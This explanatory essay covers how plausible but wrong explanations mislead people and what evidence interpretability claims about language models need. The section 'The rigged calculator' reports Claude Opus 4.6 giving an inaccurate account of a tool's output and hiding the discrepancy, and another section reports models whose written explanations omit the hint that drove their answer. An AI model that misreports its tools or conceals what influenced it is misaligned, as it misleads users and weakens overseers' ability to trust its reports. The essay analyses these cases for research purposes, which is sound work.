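Common sense offers little protection against explanations that sound right but are wrong. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument against the correct answer, "bedroom", was that many households share their bedrooms.

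On questions about social situations, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones when people saw no argument. An argument in favour of each answer cut this lead to 1.03. It raised the scores of wrong answers and slightly lowered those of right ones, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Showing arguments on both sides cut the lead to 0.97, so two-sided explanations didn't help here, although they seemed to in Palod and colleagues' study. On a second set of questions, two-sided explanations cut the lead from 1.94 to 1.46.

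*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy from explanations of varying persuasiveness. People who saw only the AI's prediction already relied on it more when it was right. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with a neutral explanation or the prediction alone.

Technical training doesn't solve the problem either. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted and misused tools that show how much each input contributed to a prediction, and that few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that practitioners usually had no principled way to choose between conflicting attributions.

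### Why wrong explanations sound right

How much a reader can infer from an explanation that makes sense depends on how often wrong explanations make sense too:

odds that it is right, given that it makes sense = odds beforehand × (share of right explanations that make sense ÷ share of wrong ones that make sense)

As a made-up example, suppose half of the explanations a reader might see are right. If 60% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones make sense, an explanation that makes sense has an 80% chance of being right. If 90% of both make sense, the chance stays at 50%, so making sense is no evidence that an explanation is right.

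The ratio can also fall below 1 when a model works in a way that people find strange. For example, the film-review classifier relied on the word "trailer", which sounded like a silly reason but was the true one. If half of all explanations were right, and 30% of the right ones made sense but 90% of the wrong ones did, an explanation that made sense would have a 25% chance of being right.

Developers lower the ratio when they train language models to write text that people like. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that this training favours "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, over "likely" ones, which are probably true, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Peter Lipton. In experiments on making compiled programs run better, where a model can observe little of what determines the result, the model's changes succeeded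 31 percentage points more often than its explanations of them were correct. The explanations remained coherent even when they were wrong, so readers couldn't have used coherence to find the errors.

Researchers also filter explanations by keeping those that make sense and discarding the rest. Trying many layers or settings, like testing thousands of features, makes it likely that at least one will produce a sensible but false explanation. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers won't know about the other attempts. The discarded results may also include a true explanation of a strange mechanism.

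### Naming in advance what would prove a claim wrong

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes a way to limit this kind of selection. Before they see the final results, researchers should decide what they will measure, which control could defeat the claim, and what result would count as a pass. They can revise the method on one part of the data, but they analyse the final test data only once. If the method fails there, they can't try another.

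The proposal concerns the claim that a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Eftekharizadeh gave three small models a hint that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and they chose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. Their explanations mentioned the expert only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of the time. But a model could use the hint when explaining its answer without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations. For each kind of evidence that researchers usually offer, some result would count against the claim.

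| Evidence that the explanation uses the hint | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect on the explanation | Other components of the same kind, in the same layers, carry as much |
| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Activations from a run with a different hint change it by the same amount |
| A direction encodes which option the hint named, and editing it changes the explanation | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has the same effect |

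Copying activations from the original hint shifted the model's predictions for the start of its explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a different hint shifted the predictions by 0.189, so almost none of the shift depended on which option the hint named.

The main test used directions, and a model passed only if it met three conditions:

1. The effect of editing the real direction is distinguishable from zero.
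2. A control direction has less than half that effect, even at the upper end of the margin of error.
3. The control direction's effect is close to zero, within 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint.

In the strongest case among the three main models, the direction encoded the hint very accurately, and editing the direction had a clear effect, larger than that of editing a random direction with similar geometry. Many papers would have reported no further test. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so the model failed the second condition. None of the three passed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with this problem and left the rule unchanged.

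Failing the test doesn't show that a model ignores the hint when it explains itself. Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", because the hint could act through parts of the network that nobody tested. The models were also far smaller than the ones most people use. A rule fixed in advance can still be badly chosen, but it keeps the persuasiveness of the resulting story from influencing the verdict.

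### What plausibility is still good for

A correct explanation is of little use to people who can't follow it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. They suggest using language models to translate technical explanations into ordinary language and adjust the detail for each reader. A loan officer could then act on an attribution without understanding gradients. Plausibility helps here because another method supplies the evidence for the explanation. The translation can still introduce errors, such as causal claims that the original didn't make, so Herrewijnen and colleagues want a verification step. They also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

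They also suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument about the answer, not as a report on how the model reached it. A medical system could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would check that evidence against the patient's records, so it wouldn't matter whether the text described the model's computation.

Whether an explanation sounds right is a useful guide only if the reader can check the argument. In Fan and colleagues' study, people who said they had relied on their own knowledge gave right answers an average trust score of 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. That gap was about twenty times as large as the gap among people who relied on the explanation. However, those who relied on their own knowledge accounted for less than a quarter of the ratings.

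## What to check before relying on each kind of claim

Readers who can't check the argument for an explanation can still ask what tests the explanation has passed. How much testing is enough depends on how they plan to use it. Deciding that a model is safe requires more testing than looking for leads to investigate, because a wrong lead may only waste an afternoon, while wrongly judging a model safe could put a dangerous one into use. The table gives a minimum for each kind of claim. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, so others could reasonably set the minimum higher or lower.

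| Kind of claim | Content of the claim | Minimum evidence | Control that could sink it | Decision it can then support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | An activation contains certain information, or the model uses it in a certain way | The theme recurs, and a different kind of method confirms it | A model that sees only the input writes the same thing | What to investigate next |
| Input attribution | Changing part of the input in a stated way changes the output by a stated amount | Somebody makes the change, in natural wording, and gets the predicted effect | Changing low-scoring parts has as large an effect | What to change or test in this input |
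| Neuron or learned feature | It is active on a certain concept and has a certain effect | The label predicts activity on new texts, including near misses, and an intervention has the predicted effect | Labels score as well on a random network, or equally important units have the same effect | Whether to use it for monitoring or steering on similar texts |
| Circuit | Certain parts, connected in a certain way, produce a behaviour | The circuit is faithful and complete, and a swap produces a new answer that the researchers predicted | A different circuit passes the same tests | What a particular change to the model will do |

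### Text explanations

The sentence "the model takes the user for a Russian speaker" can mean that an activation contains information about Russian, or that the model acts on that information. An NLA explanation from a single token is too little evidence for either claim. At a minimum, the same theme should recur across tokens, and a different kind of method should support the claim, because an NLA can repeat its own mistakes.

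The control for a description of an activation is to ask a reader model the same question with only the original input, not the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) used this control and found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the model could work out from the input alone. Barez and colleagues describe a shortcut that would explain such results, where the reader reconstructs the input from the activation and then guesses an explanation from that input. They cite recent studies that found this problem severe and widespread.

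If a model that sees only the user's message also guesses "Russian speaker", the NLA's text may be the same sort of guess. The model under study might still have drawn that conclusion from the message, but the NLA's text would no longer be good evidence that it did. For a chain of thought, the equivalent control is to plant a hint and, if it changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

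A text explanation that meets the minimum justifies further work. Acting on a claim about the model's processing also requires an intervention, such as the edit that changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

### Input attributions

Once somebody has named a replacement for "dull", they can run the model on the new sentence and compare the result with the score. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the gap:

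effect-size error = average of |predicted effect − measured effect|

Suppose the scores predict that replacing "dull" will lower the margin by 1.8 points and replacing "cannot" will lower it by 0.9, but replacing the words one at a time lowers it by 1.5 and 0.2. The scores rank the two words correctly, but their average error is (0.3 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.5 points, more than twice the actual drop for "cannot".

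The control is to change the words that scored low, which would show that the attribution in the trailer story is faulty. Changing some words together also helps, in case two are redundant.

An attribution that passes supports decisions about this input and this kind of change, but not about other changes.

### Neurons and learned features

A label can be right on every text that researchers have examined and still name the wrong concept. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data where all the doctors are men and no other men appear. A neuron that leads the model to write the Spanish masculine "el" could be detecting either doctors or men. If it detects doctors rather than men, the model may be choosing gender by profession, which would be a bias. Only sentences unlike the training data can show which it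 detects, so the minimum includes near misses.

The test texts should also resemble the texts where someone will use the label. In a study that Lee and colleagues cite, a feature linked to refusal in chat conversations did not carry over when the same model read web text. Learned features also depend on the tool. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The missing features may be real, since a larger SAE can capture more, but a feature that appears in a second SAE is less likely to be an accident of training.

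Researchers can check the labels by running the method on a network with random weights, because SAE labels can score about as well there as on a trained network. The unit's effect needs a separate control. Researchers often compare the unit with randomly chosen ones, but Eftekharizadeh argues that the comparison units should matter as much to the model overall as the unit being tested. Any unit that helps the model write fluent text will affect a test based on that text, so it will easily show a larger effect than random units, whatever it detects.

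If switching off the unit has no effect, the model may still represent the concept across many units, but the result counts against using that one unit to control the model. For monitoring, users also need to know the false-alarm rate when the concept occurs as often as they expect in practice.

### Circuits

A circuit claim covers more of the model than a neuron claim, so it needs more tests. Faithfulness alone favoured the worse of the two indirect-object circuits, so the minimum adds completeness and a swap like the one that produced "Sacramento". Barez and colleagues add a test of whether the circuit matters mainly for the behaviour in question:

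specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| ÷ sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

If switching off a circuit lowers the margin by 3.0 on questions about capitals and by 1.0 on each of three unrelated tasks, its specificity is 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. With only one of those control tasks, it would be 0.75. The score therefore means little unless researchers name the controls, and it is valid only if they measure every effect on the same scale.

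The most serious check on a circuit is to look for a different circuit that passes the same tests. If there is one, researchers can't say which of them the model relies on. So a circuit can support a decision to make a particular change, provided someone checks the result, but it can't support an assurance that a dangerous ability is gone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also warns that when scientists study a model to learn about the world, a mechanism they find in the model is a hypothesis about the world. Biologists, for example, would still have to test whether a mechanism found in a model of proteins holds for proteins themselves.

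### The rigged calculator

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output looked wrong. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user but told it to report results accurately. It reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

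Anthropic has published two accounts of what happened next. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception. The model may have meant to deceive, but such features might also be active when a text merely contains an error.

The attribution graph then suggested a more innocent explanation. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the reply, but the earlier one had more influence. The graph therefore added a specific route from the question to the wrong report, which neither the transcript nor the deception features had provided.

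The later account, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, starts with NLA text suggesting that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to it, then presents the attribution graph as a check on that idea. The system card presents the graph first, and gives text readings only for the words that follow the answer. The order matters because seeing the graph first could influence how the text is read, whereas a prediction made beforehand could have failed. The case is therefore better evidence that the two methods agree than that the text predicted what the graph would show.

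The text readings also bear on whether the model knew that its report was false. They mentioned deception at the point where the model gave the answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That is plausible, but NLAs often leave things out, so the lack of any mention of deception at the earlier words is weak evidence that the model had not planned it.

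The researchers also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" So it could spot the mismatch, but perhaps only when rereading the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same problem with asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested.

Neither account reports suppressing the "ends in 91" feature. If the graph is right, suppressing it while the model reads the question should make the model report 492. A simpler check would be to give the model problems it can't solve without the tool. With no answer of its own to return to, it should report whatever the tool gives.

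Developers can train the model to report tool results accurately without waiting for these tests, because the transcript alone shows that it reported them inaccurately. The internal evidence helps developers decide whether to look for a wider habit of deception. It makes a planned lie less likely in this case, but it comes from only one kind of problem.

### The replies in Russian

Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The model replied in Russian to one distressed user who was awake at 3 a.m. and mentioned drinking vodka. The obvious guess is that the word "vodka" triggered the switch.

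| Step | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Text readings | Mentions of Russian began at the word "next", before "vodka" | Whether the text was made up |
| SAE | A feature for Russia became active at the same word | Whether this information affected the reply |
| Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" | The reply was still in Russian, so "vodka" was not necessary | Which cue the model had used |
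| Five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language | The text mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and seldom mentioned other foreign languages | Whether such text also appears when the model doesn't switch |
| Inspecting the training data | Some prompts had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language | Whether those examples caused the switching |

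Besides naming a language, the text at the word "sitting" described the message as broken English that was probably translated from Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and later found faulty examples that matched. Finding them is the strongest step because the examples exist whether or not anyone can read activations correctly. They also explain why the model might have learned to detect faint signs of translation, since those signs would have predicted the language of the reply.

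But a large training set contains many faults, so people looking for one that fits their theory may well find one. The direct test would be to retrain the model with the faulty replies translated into English and see whether the switching stops. Neither account reports this test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis, while Anthropic's summary for general readers says that the data "caused" the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues' rule is that a claim should not go beyond its evidence, so the first wording is right. The evidence is enough to justify repairing the data, which was wrong in any case, but the problem shouldn't be considered solved until someone checks whether the new model still switches languages.

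### How much a second test adds

In both investigations, several methods supported the same conclusion. The odds calculation for explanations that make sense also shows how much such agreement should raise confidence. Each test the claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by the test's likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing if the claim is true divided by the chance of passing if it is false.

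Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4. If it passes a test with a ratio of 4, the odds become even. If it also passes an independent test with a ratio of 5, they rise to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. But if the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first, its ratio might be only 1.2, and the odds would rise to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%.

The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 claims. The first test passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The second passes 90% of the true claims that remain. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it passes 18% of the remaining false claims, but if it shares the first test's errors, it passes 75%.

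| | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 1 to 4 |
| After the first test | 160 | 160 | 1 to 1 |
| After an independent second test | 144 | 29 | 5 to 1 |
| After a second test that shares errors | 144 | 120 | 1.2 to 1 |

The second test could have a ratio of 5 when used alone but only 1.2 here, because the false claims that reach it are the ones most likely to pass it. So published accuracy figures for two separate tools don't show how much to trust a claim the tools agree on.

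### Which methods share errors

Whether two methods are independent depends on the claim. In the Russian case, the text reader and the SAE both worked on the model's activations. The reader is a language model, so its text could be made up, while an SAE is simpler and probably less prone to that kind of error. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the activation contained information about Russia. It is almost no evidence that this information caused the reply, because neither method tested that.

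Tools trained on the same activations can also inherit the same problems from them. Some models have a few activation values far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested letting these values bypass the SAE, and on five of eight models, labels for the most important features then predicted those features' activity better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had trouble with unusually large activations when they trained an NLA on Gemma 3 27B, and they now rescale all activations to the same length. Without such precautions, an SAE and an NLA might both be wrong on the same inputs.

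The model that writes or grades the labels is another common source of error. In the same SAE study, one language model wrote labels and another used them to predict activity, and then the two swapped roles. For Pythia-1.4B, the ordinary SAE's labels scored 0.551 in one arrangement and 0.669 in the other, where guessing would score 0.5. Bypassing the large values raised the scores to 0.732 and 0.743. Because scores improved in both arrangements, the improvement is less likely to come from a quirk of one labeller.

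NLAs raise a similar concern. Their training starts with summaries that Claude wrote. The prompt for those summaries asked what a language model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it "deliberately leads the witness". If another Claude model later finds the NLA's text convincing, that may be because the model and the NLA have the same idea of what a language model ought to think.

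Input attribution methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values may also give the same misleading scores if they are calculated from the same unsuitable baseline. Researchers can also create agreement between methods, since someone who has read the NLA's text may group the features in an attribution graph to match it. Asking a colleague who hasn't seen the text to interpret the graph would reduce that risk.

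Comparing every method with an outside result helps reveal errors the methods share. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined four measures of how far a language model uses the same internal representations for different languages. The measures disagreed across 21 models, apparently because activations tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions. The researchers then compared each measure with how well skills learned in one language carried over to others. One measure had a correlation of 0.90 with this result, and it was the only one whose correlation survived controls for model size, model family and differences between tasks.

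*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts a more general approach from psychology to AI tests. In this approach, which Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, researchers measure several concepts with several methods and compare all the results. For interpretability, this could mean using an NLA, an SAE and a probe to look for both "Russian" and "deception" in many transcripts. The three methods' readings for "Russian" should agree closely. If the NLA's readings for "Russian" instead rise and fall with its readings for "deception" in transcripts where the two are unrelated, the correlation comes from the NLA itself.

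### Two published scorecards

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and after small changes, and predictive if researchers can use it to forecast what should happen under new conditions.

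| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four families meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models are built to predict through concepts that experts chose, so an expert can change a concept and see how the prediction changes.

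These ratings are judgements about whole families of explanation, so they are a poor guide to any one claim. Attention is rated "No" for falsifiability, for example, yet Jain and Wallace tested a claim about it by swapping the attention weights. Probing is rated best overall, but even a reproducible probe may read information that the model never uses.

Barez and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, gives researchers things to measure and leaves the verdict to them. It has five dimensions:

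- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's scores match the effects of real interventions.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- Stability is whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases.
- Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

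Researchers should choose baselines first, then report all five results separately, including failures. An explanation that people find helpful could do badly on causal validity, and an average would hide this.

Applying the framework would have revealed several of the problems for which Lee and colleagues' table gives only indirect evidence, but its measures need careful interpretation. Its sufficiency score doesn't subtract the fully ablated model's margin, so a circuit with no parts can score above zero. The framework also compares circuits with random sets of parts of the same size, the comparison Eftekharizadeh considers too easy. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may suit some cases better, that pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and that running every test may require too many resources for large studies.

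The two scorecards are not fully independent, since Fazl Barez is an author of both. Neither rates text explanations or gives specific advice for testing them. Lek and colleagues come closest to doing so. They score how informative an NLA's text is separately from whether the input supports its claims and how well it is written, but their scores don't cover claims about how the model uses the information.

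*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grading individual claims, rather than whole methods, from A to E. It includes a tool that uses a language model to check a written account of a circuit against a list of required evidence. This could quickly reveal, for example, that a paper never tested its circuit for completeness. Somebody still has to examine the experiment, because the tool would not detect a badly designed test.
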